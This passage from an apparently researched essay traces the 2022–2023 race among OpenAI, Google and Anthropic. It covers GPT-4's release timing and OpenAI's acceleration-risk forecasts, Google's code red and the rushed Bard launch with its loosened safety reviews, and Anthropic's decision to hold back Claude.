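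Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that GPT-4 was safe enough to release. The Federation of American Scientists compared OpenAI's process with the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and found that OpenAI had done much of what the framework recommends. But the framework lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The forecasts in section 2.12

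Safety testing would be useful to any developer, even one without rivals. Section 2.12 of the system card, "Acceleration", is more unusual because it deals with the effect of GPT-4's release on OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring more advanced AI sooner. In a footnote, it quoted its Charter's promise to stop competing with a project that came close to AGI first.

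OpenAI wrote that its worry about racing was "one of the reasons" it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching GPT-4. It did not say how much of that time it would have needed anyway. If testing and retraining alone took six months, the worry may not have delayed the release at all. The six-month figure is also a bit uncertain. Soon after the launch, readers quoted a version of GPT-4's system card that gave eight months, which is longer than the seven months between the end of training and the launch. The later version gives six months, with a footnote explaining that some safety work started earlier.

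The company also recruited forecasters, whom it chose for their records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the timing of GPT-4's release, its publicity and the way OpenAI would make money from the model would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the release by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3.

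OpenAI did respond to the idea of quieter publicity, writing that recent launches had shown its limits, especially when a product made new abilities easy to use. It didn't name a launch, but ChatGPT is the obvious example. This is a reasonable point, but it only shows that modest publicity may not be enough. More publicity could still do harm, and OpenAI did not promote GPT-4 modestly. The first paragraph of the GPT-4 technical report mentioned that the model scored in about the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam.

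OpenAI gave no response at all to the other prediction. It did not say whether it had considered waiting another six months, or why it decided against it. It also left out most of what a reader would need to judge the forecast:

- how many forecasters took part, and when
- which indicators they used
- how much acceleration they thought the delay would prevent
- what they predicted about ways of making money from GPT-4

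The timing matters because forecasters who answered before ChatGPT's release would have pictured a much calmer industry than the one GPT-4 entered.

In a separate evaluation of international effects, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was most likely to have an impact by increasing demand for competing products in other countries. It listed other factors that could speed up AI development, including government innovation policies and the exchange of knowledge between scientists. It described its approach to forecasting acceleration as "still experimental".

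In the technical report, OpenAI credits this work to four employees, Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker. Kokotajlo later left and became one of the company's best-known critics. OpenAI deserves some credit for asking the question, and more for publishing the forecast, which made its own decision look worse and which it could easily have left out.

### What else filled the months

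The seven months were not solely a safety delay, because OpenAI was also turning GPT-4 into a product. The credits in the technical report list 26 people under model safety, along with teams that worked on longer inputs, images, the website, the developer interface, reliability, and running the model efficiently. Many people appear under several headings, and the report does not date their work, so the list can't show which task took longest. But some of this work made GPT-4 more capable while others were testing it. The longer inputs are one reason ARC's results did not fully apply to the version OpenAI released.

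Demand for ChatGPT may also have contributed to the delay. In the column reprinted by Picciano, Roose described GPT-4 as "nearly ready" in mid-November, but it came out four months later. In between, OpenAI was short of computing power for ChatGPT alone. Altman put the cost of an average conversation at a few cents, which Roose estimated would add up to millions of dollars a week. It would have been hard to offer a larger model to the same users in December or January. OpenAI eventually limited GPT-4 to paying customers, which would have kept demand down and brought in money.

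Microsoft had its own schedule for releasing GPT-4. Citing people familiar with the product and its release plans, Albergotti (2023) reported on 1 February in *ChatGPT is about to get even better* that Microsoft would add GPT-4 to its search engine Bing within weeks. Microsoft launched Bing Chat that month with an early version of GPT-4, according to the encyclopedia article *GPT-4*. Microsoft had also reportedly tested a version in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, the joint body meant to review OpenAI's models before release.

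Members of the public were already using a form of GPT-4 about six months after its training ended, weeks before OpenAI ran its last safety tests on the launch version. OpenAI's own release came seven months after training, but the partnership kept the model from the public for less time than that.

There is little sign that OpenAI postponed GPT-4's release. Roose described a plan to release it in early 2023, and the actual date of 14 March still fits that. Neither he nor Albergotti gave an exact date that OpenAI then missed. ChatGPT's growth or the safety work might have delayed GPT-4 by a few weeks, but nobody has shown that either did.

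Executives rushed out ChatGPT for fear of rivals but kept to the later date for GPT-4, which gives some support to the case for caution. If they had acted only out of fear of a competitor, they would presumably have tried to release GPT-4 sooner too. They may have thought the model needed more safety work, or it may not have been finished. Roose's phrase "nearly ready" fits either explanation.

On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic released its chatbot Claude and Google announced that it was adding generative AI to Docs, Sheets and its other office software. Fortune (2023) contrasted Google's talk of responsible AI with a report from the previous day that Microsoft had laid off one of its responsible-AI teams. Launches like these usually take weeks to prepare, so the shared date may be a coincidence, but it shows how crowded the market had become since November.

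### How the wait compares with other models

Seven months was a long wait for OpenAI. It had held GPT-3.5 for a few months at most, since that model finished training in early 2022 and developers could use it by March. GPT-4 was a much bigger step up in ability, which would be a good reason to test it for longer.

The delay before GPT-4's release is hard to compare with GPT-3's because OpenAI did not publish the date when GPT-3's training ended. OpenAI gave people access to GPT-3 more slowly than to GPT-4. Developers could apply to use GPT-3 from June 2020, but OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021. Developers had to join a waiting list for GPT-4 too, but ChatGPT subscribers could use it on the day it was released.

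OpenAI has rarely said when its later models finished training, so the best available comparison is how much it tested them. It seems to have tested some of them much less than GPT-4. In 2024 it reportedly squeezed the main safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Shaokyi Amdo, a spokesperson, told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was "not a frontier model", according to the article reposted as *Open AI CEO Sam Altman* (2025). TechCrunch also reported that leading AI companies seemed to have lowered their reporting standards over the previous months.

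Rivals had caught up by then, so this pattern is consistent with the idea that a lead gives a company time to be careful. But the later models were also smaller advances on their predecessors, and OpenAI had more experience with testing. Either could have shortened the process without pressure from competitors.

Outside evaluation became more common. ARC's testing team later became a separate organisation, METR. The first entry in METR's *Evaluation reports*, dated 17 March 2023, covers GPT-4 and Claude. The next, on GPT-4o, is from August 2024, but METR has since worked with OpenAI on many more models, including GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic was behind OpenAI when it let ARC test Claude, so a company evidently didn't need to be in the lead to agree to this kind of test.

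### Another six months

Critics of section 2.12 objected that OpenAI said it feared a race, recruited forecasters who predicted that waiting would help, and then released GPT-4 without waiting or explaining why not. Many members of OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on making models follow people's intentions, were also uncomfortable with the speed of the release.

One critic also suggested that OpenAI may have reasoned that, since it had already waited for months, another six would bring little extra benefit. This makes sense for safety testing, because testers tend to find the most obvious problems first. It is less convincing for acceleration, because rivals have no GPT-4 to copy or beat until it is on the market, and the last month of delay may slow rivals as much as the first. The forecasters expected the further delay to help, but OpenAI did not publish the size of the effect, so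 nobody outside the company can tell whether the benefit would have been small.

A better defence is that it was too late for holding back GPT-4 to make a difference, because ChatGPT had already shown the industry how popular a chatbot could be, and Google and others were hurrying to respond. Holding it back would also have conflicted with OpenAI's policy of releasing successive systems early, which it calls iterative deployment. Still, OpenAI knew all this when it wrote about acceleration risk in March 2023, and it treated that risk as something its choices about GPT-4 could affect.

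A further six months' delay, which the forecasters had favoured, would have moved the release to mid-September 2023, about three months before any rival announced a model to match GPT-4. OpenAI could probably have waited that long and still released first, though its lead would have shrunk by half to two-thirds. It could not have known this at the time, and waiting would have reduced its revenue and perhaps hurt its standing with Microsoft, which had already built a product on the model.

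## Google's "code red" and the release of Bard

How much time OpenAI could take depended on its rivals, above all Google, which had far more money and staff. Google's researchers had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT. They had also built their own chatbot years earlier, but Google had decided not to release it to the public.

### The chatbot Google held back

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began the chatbot as a side project in about 2018. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article, covers the chatbot's history. Google described the system, then called Meena, in a 2020 research paper. The Meena team wanted a limited release like that of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which at first went only to researchers. Gaurav Nemade, then a product manager on the project, said Google's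 leaders refused on the grounds that Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, then joined the team. They gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). At Google's annual conference in May 2021, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer kept asking for a public demonstration, but Pichai would not promise one. He urged them to stay at Google, but late that year they left to start a chatbot company, Character.

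Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe it was sentient. He said the company dropped the idea because his claims were causing controversy inside Google, which later fired him. By the end of the year, few people outside the company had been able to try LaMDA.

At a company-wide meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, answered that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a small startup, so it was moving more conservatively, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer*. Gizmodo reported that he and Pichai worried that a chatbot's mistakes would damage people's trust in Google's other products.

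Google also had its search engine to protect. Advertising brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue, and much of that depended on people clicking ads beside their search results. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a rival company, told the New York Times that if Google answers every question perfectly, "you won't click on any ads".

It's hard to say which of these reasons mattered most, since a chatbot that gave dangerous advice would have harmed both users and Google's business. Still, Google before ChatGPT is a useful comparison for OpenAI. It had one of the best chatbots in the world, and while no competitor was threatening search, it delayed the release but kept building stronger versions. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of search, testified in October 2023, when the US government was suing Google for monopolising search. "We were keeping it behind the covers,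 but were gradually developing it," he said, according to Fortune (2023). Unlike OpenAI, Google also had a very profitable business to lose.

### Nine days in December

A code red is a company's internal declaration of emergency, which moves staff onto a single competitive threat. Google reached that point quickly, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Kent Walker, its top lawyer, had a team preparing slides for the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who were due to discuss the safety of Google's products. On a Friday afternoon, he told the team that the agenda had changed and they would have to work through the weekend. Pichai had decided to get a set of AI products ready immediately, and Walker had to persuade the council to agree.

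The Times wrote that Google's whole agenda had changed in nine days, which would be Friday 9 December, counting from ChatGPT's release. The council met within the next few days. Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, attended. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she later paraphrased Walker's message for her staff as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line". Some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

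The public learned of the emergency on 21 December, when Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that management had declared a "code red". Drawing on a memo and an audio recording, they wrote that Pichai had upended the work of many groups and that Google had reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build AI products until the company's conference in May. Google was therefore moving some of the staff who normally protect users from harmful content into product development.

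Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also came back to help. They had spent little time at the company since 2019, but at Pichai's invitation they held several meetings with executives in December, approved plans and suggested ways to put chatbot features into search. A second Times report, from 20 January and republished by the Deccan Herald, described a slide presentation that listed more than 20 products for 2023, along with a demonstration of search with a chatbot. Many of the products were modest, including a wallpaper maker for Google's phones, a feature for trying on clothes and an application for viewing shoes in three dimensions. On the day of the report, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced about 12,000 job cuts.

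The January report said Pichai himself used the words "code red", but *Google is now the best at AI* notes that he later denied it. Either way, there is evidence of the emergency, since reporters saw the slides and heard recordings. ChatGPT was the first cause of the change at Google, though Microsoft's plans must have added to the pressure. The Times had reported the code red a month before Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new deal. In the antitrust trial, the Justice Department put the change a little too late, arguing that Google's hesitation ended once that deal and Microsoft's plans for Bing became public.

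On stage at a technology conference in October 2025, Pichai credited OpenAI with releasing a chatbot first, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. He also said that Google had been working on its own chatbot and that OpenAI's launch came as a surprise, Panchbhai reported in *Sundar Pichai Confirms Google Was Developing ChatGPT-Style AI*.

### Bard's two launches

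Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. Bard used part of LaMDA's technology, and only testers could try it at first. In Google's promotional material, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. On 8 February Alphabet's shares fell by almost 9 percent at one point and the company lost $100 billion in market value, according to Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023).

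Besides the error, Reuters blamed the fall in Google's share price on a disappointing Google event in Paris that day and investors' fear that the company was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft's preview of Bing also contained factual mistakes, yet Microsoft's shares rose. Investors were apparently punishing Google for appearing to be behind, which gave it little incentive to spend longer on testing.

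Staff who tried Bard before its public release often harshly criticized it. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers, quotes one who called Bard "a pathological liar". Another said that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February an employee asked Google in a post not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the post, and many agreed.

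Google opened Bard to some members of the public on 21 March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Google had refused for years to release a chatbot, but it released Bard 102 days after the Friday when Walker's team had to work through the weekend.

### What changed in Google's safety review

Google created a fast track for product reviews called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who assessed fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. It also planned to let development teams carry out some reviews themselves. In the January slides, Google also said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI.

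According to the Times report on the slides, Google set stricter goals for search than for its other products. Its priorities for the search demonstration were getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation. For other products, Google would try to curb problems such as hate speech and dangerous content, for instance by blocking certain words, but did not expect to prevent them.

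Google scored each product in several categories to show whether it was ready for release. In December, Gennai told her group that child safety still had to reach 100 percent, according to Bloomberg. But she said a product might need only "80, 85 percent, or something" on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, where the target had been 99. Bloomberg does not explain how Google calculated the scores, so it is hard to know how much more bias the lower target would have allowed.

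In March two reviewers from Gennai's group wrote a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a copy of an April 2023 New York Times article, reports that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks, according to two people familiar with the process. Gennai told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. She said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead.

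The accounts also differ on who made the decision. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai had overruled the evaluation. She replied that the decision was not solely hers. She said she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, safeguards and disclaimers. The specialists who thought Bard wasn't ready could not stop the release on either account, and on Gennai's account their opinion on it was irrelevant because Bard was labeled an experiment. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders had chosen that label partly because they thought the public would forgive an experiment's faults.

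Google denied that it had made safety a lower priority. Its spokesman Brian Gabriel said that responsible AI "remains a top priority". He added in the press report *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* that the company had carried out hundreds of reviews since 2018 and still applied the process to the AI it launched. Google's retrospective on 2022, *Responsible AI*, called the company's "more formalized AI Principles governance approach" key to its future. But a company can review every product and still accept more risk in each one, as the slides proposed.

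Some staff told Bloomberg that Google had made enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Nemade, who had seen Meena blocked, thought the code red was bringing some positive changes. But the review process that the code red loosened was already weaker than Google's public statements implied. Two employees said that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary, and Google had forced out the leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, well before ChatGPT existed.

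Other companies were under similar pressure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported in January that Meta employees were circulating memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. According to a passage of the Times' December 2023 article quoted by New Savanna (2023), fears of rogue chatbots and legal trouble had slowed the large technology companies, but after ChatGPT came out, "none of that mattered as much". The Times based this account on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers, as well as documents and recordings. This pressure to move faster is close to what OpenAI meant by acceleration risk, and it began before OpenAI warned of that risk in the GPT-4 system card.

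### The merger and Gemini

After releasing Bard, Google had a chatbot but still no model as good as GPT-4. For almost a decade it had run two separate AI research organisations, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. In April 2023 it merged them into Google DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who now had the job of catching up with OpenAI. That winter Hassabis had told Time magazine that AI developers needed to be careful with such a powerful technology and that not all of them were.

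The new organisation's main project was Gemini, a family of models that could handle images as well as text. According to Neowin, Google said at its conference in May that it was already training Gemini. Neowin later reported that a release was due in the autumn. By September a small group of outside companies had access. Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 and immediately put the middle version, Pro, into Bard. Fortune (2023) reported that Ultra, the largest version, which was meant to compete with GPT-4, was not due until the following year.

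### What OpenAI knew, and whether it reacted

OpenAI could follow most of this from public sources. It could read about Meena in 2020 and watch Pichai demonstrate LaMDA in 2021, and it learned of the code red no later than 21 December 2022, when the New York Times reported it. In January, Altman commented on Twitter about the change in Google's approach to risk. He wrote that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and called the change a disappointing "six-week development". He promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk with new models as they became more powerful, but did not mention that ChatGPT had prompted Google to change course.

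Soon afterwards, in an interview published on 8 February, Altman called Google's search business "lethargic" (Taylor, 2023, *ChatGPT creator aims jab at ‘lethargic’ Google*). He was promoting Microsoft's new Bing at the time, so this may not be what he told colleagues.

Altman gave a different view of the danger nearly three years later, in a podcast interview introduced in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025). If Google had decided to take OpenAI seriously in 2023, he said, "we would've been in a really bad place". According to Fast Company Middle East, he reasoned that Google had been slow to put AI at the centre of search because it did not want to give up such a good business. His account is odd given that Google had called in its founders and rushed out a chatbot, but it is fairer as a description of how Google treated search. Altman was also speaking with hindsight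 and under pressure, since Fortune (2025) reported that he had just declared a code red at OpenAI over Gemini 3.

There is little evidence that Google's code red or the release of Bard changed OpenAI's timing in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, but its executives had already planned an early 2023 release when Google declared the code red. The code red might have discouraged them from waiting longer, though no source says so.

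The most direct evidence concerns GPT-4's ability to understand images. OpenAI demonstrated this in March 2023 but gave it to only one company, Be My Eyes, which makes an app for blind and low-vision people. In September, The Information, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the situation, reported that OpenAI was racing to release the image features more widely before Google launched Gemini. OpenAI began offering them to ChatGPT subscribers later that month, more than two months before Google announced Gemini.

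OpenAI also had a safety reason for the long wait. The Decoder's *OpenAI could answer Google's Gemini with GPT-Vision and "Gobi"* (2023) cites an earlier report that the company feared people would use the feature for facial recognition, and OpenAI had blocked descriptions of people in the Be My Eyes app. LongPort's *AI Sets off a New Wave* reports a further worry that the model could solve CAPTCHAs automatically, and adds that OpenAI's engineers seemed close to resolving the legal concerns by September. They may simply have finished the work, in which case Gemini affected at most the last few weeks of the wait.

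Even so, OpenAI held the feature back while Google had nothing similar on the market, and hurried to release it when Google was about to launch a competitor. This is what one would expect if a lead makes a company more patient, and it is one of the better examples in OpenAI's favour, but it concerns one feature of a model already on sale. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI was considering a new model, code-named Gobi, but had not started training it, so there was no sign yet that Gemini had sped up OpenAI's next large model.

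### A year to catch up

Pichai's new orders reached Walker's team on 9 December 2022. Google announced a model roughly equal to GPT-4 almost exactly twelve months later. It took about thirteen and a half months to make one available to the public, counting to late January 2024, when Arena users rated the new Gemini Pro in Bard about level with GPT-4.

Those figures show how fast Google could move in an emergency when it already had LaMDA, the large language model PaLM, its own AI chips and two of the world's strongest research groups. A company building such a model without these would have needed longer.

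Google took much longer to overtake OpenAI than to match the GPT-4 of March 2023. *Google is now the best at AI* puts the overtaking at just under three years after ChatGPT's release. By May 2026, Google reported 900 million regular users of its Gemini chatbot, more than double the number a year before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

OpenAI could not have known in advance that its lead would last a year, but in spring 2023 it had good reason to think it was safe from Google for at least a few months. Google announced that May that Gemini was still in training, and OpenAI had taken seven months to release GPT-4 after it finished training. Even if Google worked twice as fast, it was unlikely to have a finished rival on sale before late summer.

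OpenAI also caused the year to begin when it did. Google had kept its chatbot from the public for more than two years, then changed its mind within nine days of ChatGPT's release. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan of launching a chatbot with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google had reacted just as fast and taken just as long, Google would have announced its match for GPT-4 in about March 2024, more than three months later than it did. OpenAI might have gained less time than that, since another company's chatbot could have alarmed Google first, and Google was improving its models anyway. Anthropic had also caught up by March 2024. On this estimate, OpenAI gave up about a quarter of the time it would otherwise have had before Google caught up by hurrying ChatGPT out to beat a rival that was not about to launch.

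## Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude

A rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic did have a working chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, but had decided not to launch it. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

Google had also kept a chatbot from the public, but it had a search business to protect. Anthropic was a startup of about 50 people with no comparable business at risk, and a successful launch could have made it well known.

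### When Claude was ready

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before Claude's launch, that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". Perrigo, in the 2024 Time article *Inside Anthropic*, wrote that training ended in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT came out. Both dates could be right if Anthropic trained the underlying model in spring and then spent some months turning it into a chatbot.

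By the middle of the year, Anthropic had a version of Claude that ran inside Slack, a workplace messaging service, according to Summify's summary of an interview with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown. Anthropic kept testing the model's safety internally. The Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, also tested Claude.

Anthropic held Claude back for nine to twelve months, counting from spring. Counting from Perrigo's date, the delay was only about six and a half months, slightly less than the seven months OpenAI held back GPT-4. By that measure the two companies behaved similarly, except that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime and Anthropic launched nothing.

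Anthropic did not slow its training. It argued in the essay that safety researchers need the most capable models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety techniques work only on large models. *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (Roose, 2023) described a leaked fundraising document in which the company sought as much as $5 billion for its next model, which it expected to be ten times as capable as the best then available.

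### Why Anthropic waited

In the March 2023 essay, Anthropic explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It therefore published little of its research on making models more capable and tried to be careful about demonstrating what the best models could do. It had begun to offer Claude to users because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. After ChatGPT, Claude showed the world much less that was new than it would have in summer 2022.

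Roose, who spent several weeks at the company in 2023, said instead that it held the chatbot back because employees feared how people might misuse it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has since told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely, NDTV reported. Anthropic may well have had both worries, but the fear of starting a race explains the timing better, because a rival's launch removes that fear but does not make a chatbot harder to misuse.

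Anthropic or its staff gave all these explanations after ChatGPT's success, when a decision not to launch looked far-sighted. Brown's account is quite useful because it is less flattering. According to Summify's summary of his interview, Lightcone Podcast's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), he said Anthropic delayed the release because it was unsure how Claude would affect society and had not built enough of the infrastructure needed to serve the public. InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, another summary of the interview, adds that Anthropic hesitated to launch products until ChatGPT showed their potential.

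A lack of money alone probably did not stop Anthropic from releasing Claude. In 2022, the company received an investment of more than $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. But the founders needed hundreds of millions of dollars for processors to train large models, and any processor used to answer the public's questions could not be used for training at the same time.

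Anthropic's actions after 30 November suggest that Brown's practical reason mattered. If fear of starting a race had been the only obstacle, the company could have launched Claude in December. Instead it took another three and a half months, and even then it approved users individually. When Roose visited the following summer, Anthropic had 160 staff, and engineers were still finishing a ChatGPT-style interface for Claude 2, the first version open to the general public. Anthropic may have sincerely feared starting a race and also been unable to run a popular chatbot in 2022.

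### Claude's delay as a costly signal

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, uses Claude's delay as a case study. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank where Toner worked while she was on OpenAI's board, published it. The paper is mainly for policymakers who want to know what governments and companies really intend to do with AI.

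They looked for costly signals, which are acts that show intent because they would be expensive to fake. Any company can claim to care about safety, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth *B*. An act is good evidence of caution if it costs a careful company less than *B* and a careless company more than *B*, because then only the careful one will find it worthwhile. Giving up sales can work this way, since a company that mainly wants to win the market will mind losing those sales more.

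CSET distinguished four kinds of cost. A government or company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building facilities to test AI systems. It can take on installment costs, which it pays later, such as long-term monitoring of how data centres use their chips. Or it can take on reducible costs, which it may earn back over time, such as investments in models that are easier to interpret.

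Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed Claude's delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up future revenue that it could not recover. They thought the delay made the company's commitment to safety more credible, because waiting until another company had released something similar showed that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

"Decoding Intentions" is less favorable about OpenAI's signals. Researchers had welcomed the GPT-4 system card for its frank account of the model's risks, but the paper argues that it did less to persuade a wider audience that OpenAI cared about safety, because it was overshadowed by actions OpenAI hadn't meant as signals, above all the release of ChatGPT. The paper presumes that OpenAI published no similar safety report for ChatGPT because developers could already use the model. But the launch pushed competitors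 to speed up or get around their own safety reviews, as Google did with its "Green Lane". The paper also mentions criticism of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of people who labelled its data, and users' success in getting past its safeguards.

This is a fair reading of how OpenAI looked from outside, but it is weaker evidence of what the company intended, since its staff had expected little of ChatGPT. The system card was also more than a gesture, because it followed months of real testing.

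The same doubt applies to Anthropic. Perrigo wrote that the delay probably cost the company billions of dollars, but nobody knew that in summer 2022. If Anthropic expected as little of a public chatbot as OpenAI did, it thought it was giving up much less. A signal's strength depends on what the sender expected to lose. Outsiders also can't easily tell a company that is holding back on principle from one that lacks enough servers. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send a signal without doing the thing it stands for.

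### Altman's objection

Altman met Toner to discuss the paper and described the conversation in an email to colleagues that the New York Times obtained. He wrote that he had reprimanded her and that the paper endangered OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he added, as quoted by Futurism. According to the Times, Toner defended the paper as an academic one about how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of the countries and companies developing AI. Altman felt they disagreed about how much damage the paper had done.

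Senior people at OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever, then discussed whether Toner should leave the board. She said in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her out. OpenAI did not reply to Fortune's request for comment (Fortune, 2024). The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a similar New Yorker report, based on one person familiar with the events, that Altman had set directors against each other over her. In November 2023, Sutskever joined Toner and two other directors in firing Altman, who was back within five days.

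Altman had some reason to object to Toner's criticism, because most companies expect directors to raise complaints in private and a regulator could quote a director's criticism against the company. But OpenAI's board was supposed to guard against the kind of race the paper described. In the published parts of the email, Altman complained about the harm to OpenAI and did not dispute the paper's claims about ChatGPT or Claude.

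### How much time the delay bought

Amodei told Kamath that "probably the world gained a few months". The dates roughly support him. Anthropic finished Claude around the end of August 2022. If it had launched the chatbot then, and the public had reacted as it did to ChatGPT, the boom would have begun about three months earlier.

If OpenAI had kept to its plan of launching a chatbot with GPT-4, the boom might have started six and a half months after Claude was ready. The false rumour of a launch therefore roughly halved the delay that Anthropic might have achieved by holding Claude back. This assumes that Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT, which is doubtful because Anthropic was a little-known startup without much capacity to serve users.

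Anthropic's restraint had more effect outside OpenAI. Perrigo found that many people in the AI safety community trusted Amodei more than Altman because they saw the delay as proof that Anthropic put safety ahead of money and fame. Roose thought the company's caution had helped its image and strengthened its influence with lawmakers and regulators. OpenAI's executives, whose behaviour mattered most in November 2022, apparently knew that Claude existed but not that Anthropic meant to hold it back.

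### What Anthropic gave up

The case against the delay is that Anthropic lost a market and the race began anyway. Amodei accepts much of this, calling the delay "very commercially expensive" and saying that Anthropic had probably "ceded the lead on consumer AI". In 2024 he told Perrigo that he suspected the delay was the right decision but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

It is hard to measure how much Anthropic lost by holding back Claude, and Anthropic has a reason to make the loss sound large, since a bigger sacrifice is a more impressive signal. OpenAI struggled to keep ChatGPT running even with Microsoft's backing, so Anthropic, with 50 people, might have lost many of its new users if it had launched first. The delay also did not keep Anthropic out of the industry. By mid-2024 it had raised more than $7 billion, had about 500 employees, and had built a model better than the original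 GPT-4. Anthropic gave up its chance to introduce chatbots to the public, and got a few months' delay and a reputation that helped it with policymakers.

Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory. Two players would both do better if they cooperated, but each gains by betraying the other whatever the other does. By this logic, a chatbot developer should launch whether or not its rival waits, because waiting gives up the market to the rival.

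OpenAI was content to wait until it thought a rival was about to move. This looks more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each player is willing to wait as long as it believes the other will, so reassurance can prevent a race, which it can't do in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether a public promise would have worked

Anthropic did reassure some people privately. According to *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum discussion, the investor Dustin Moskovitz said Amodei had promised him that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier". Others in AI safety had got a similar impression from senior Anthropic staff, though nobody could produce a quotation. After Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, people who followed the company closely could not agree on what it had promised or whether it had broken its word. OpenAI could hardly have relied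 on such unclear private assurances in 2022.

A public statement that Anthropic would not launch Claude before someone else released a similar chatbot would have directly contradicted the rumour. OpenAI could easily have checked whether Anthropic kept its word, since a company can't launch a consumer chatbot in secret. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a promise only has to raise the other side's confidence enough to prevent a drastic response, and only has to hold until the situation changes. Anthropic's promise would have had to hold until GPT-4 was ready, about four months later.

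Patell and Guest also explain why such promises often fail. Breaking the promise has to do even an aggressive player more harm than good, or that player could make the promise and break it when that became useful. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take over or existing ones come to want different things. OpenAI's executives had worked with Amodei until late 2020 and knew him well, but they might still have doubted that a young company in need of money would pass up the chance to be first.

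Announcing a chatbot too powerful to release could also have created the excitement about chatbots that Anthropic was trying to avoid. Sceptics told Roose that AI companies already used fear as marketing. A promise from Anthropic would have covered only Anthropic, while some of OpenAI's executives were worried about competitors in general.

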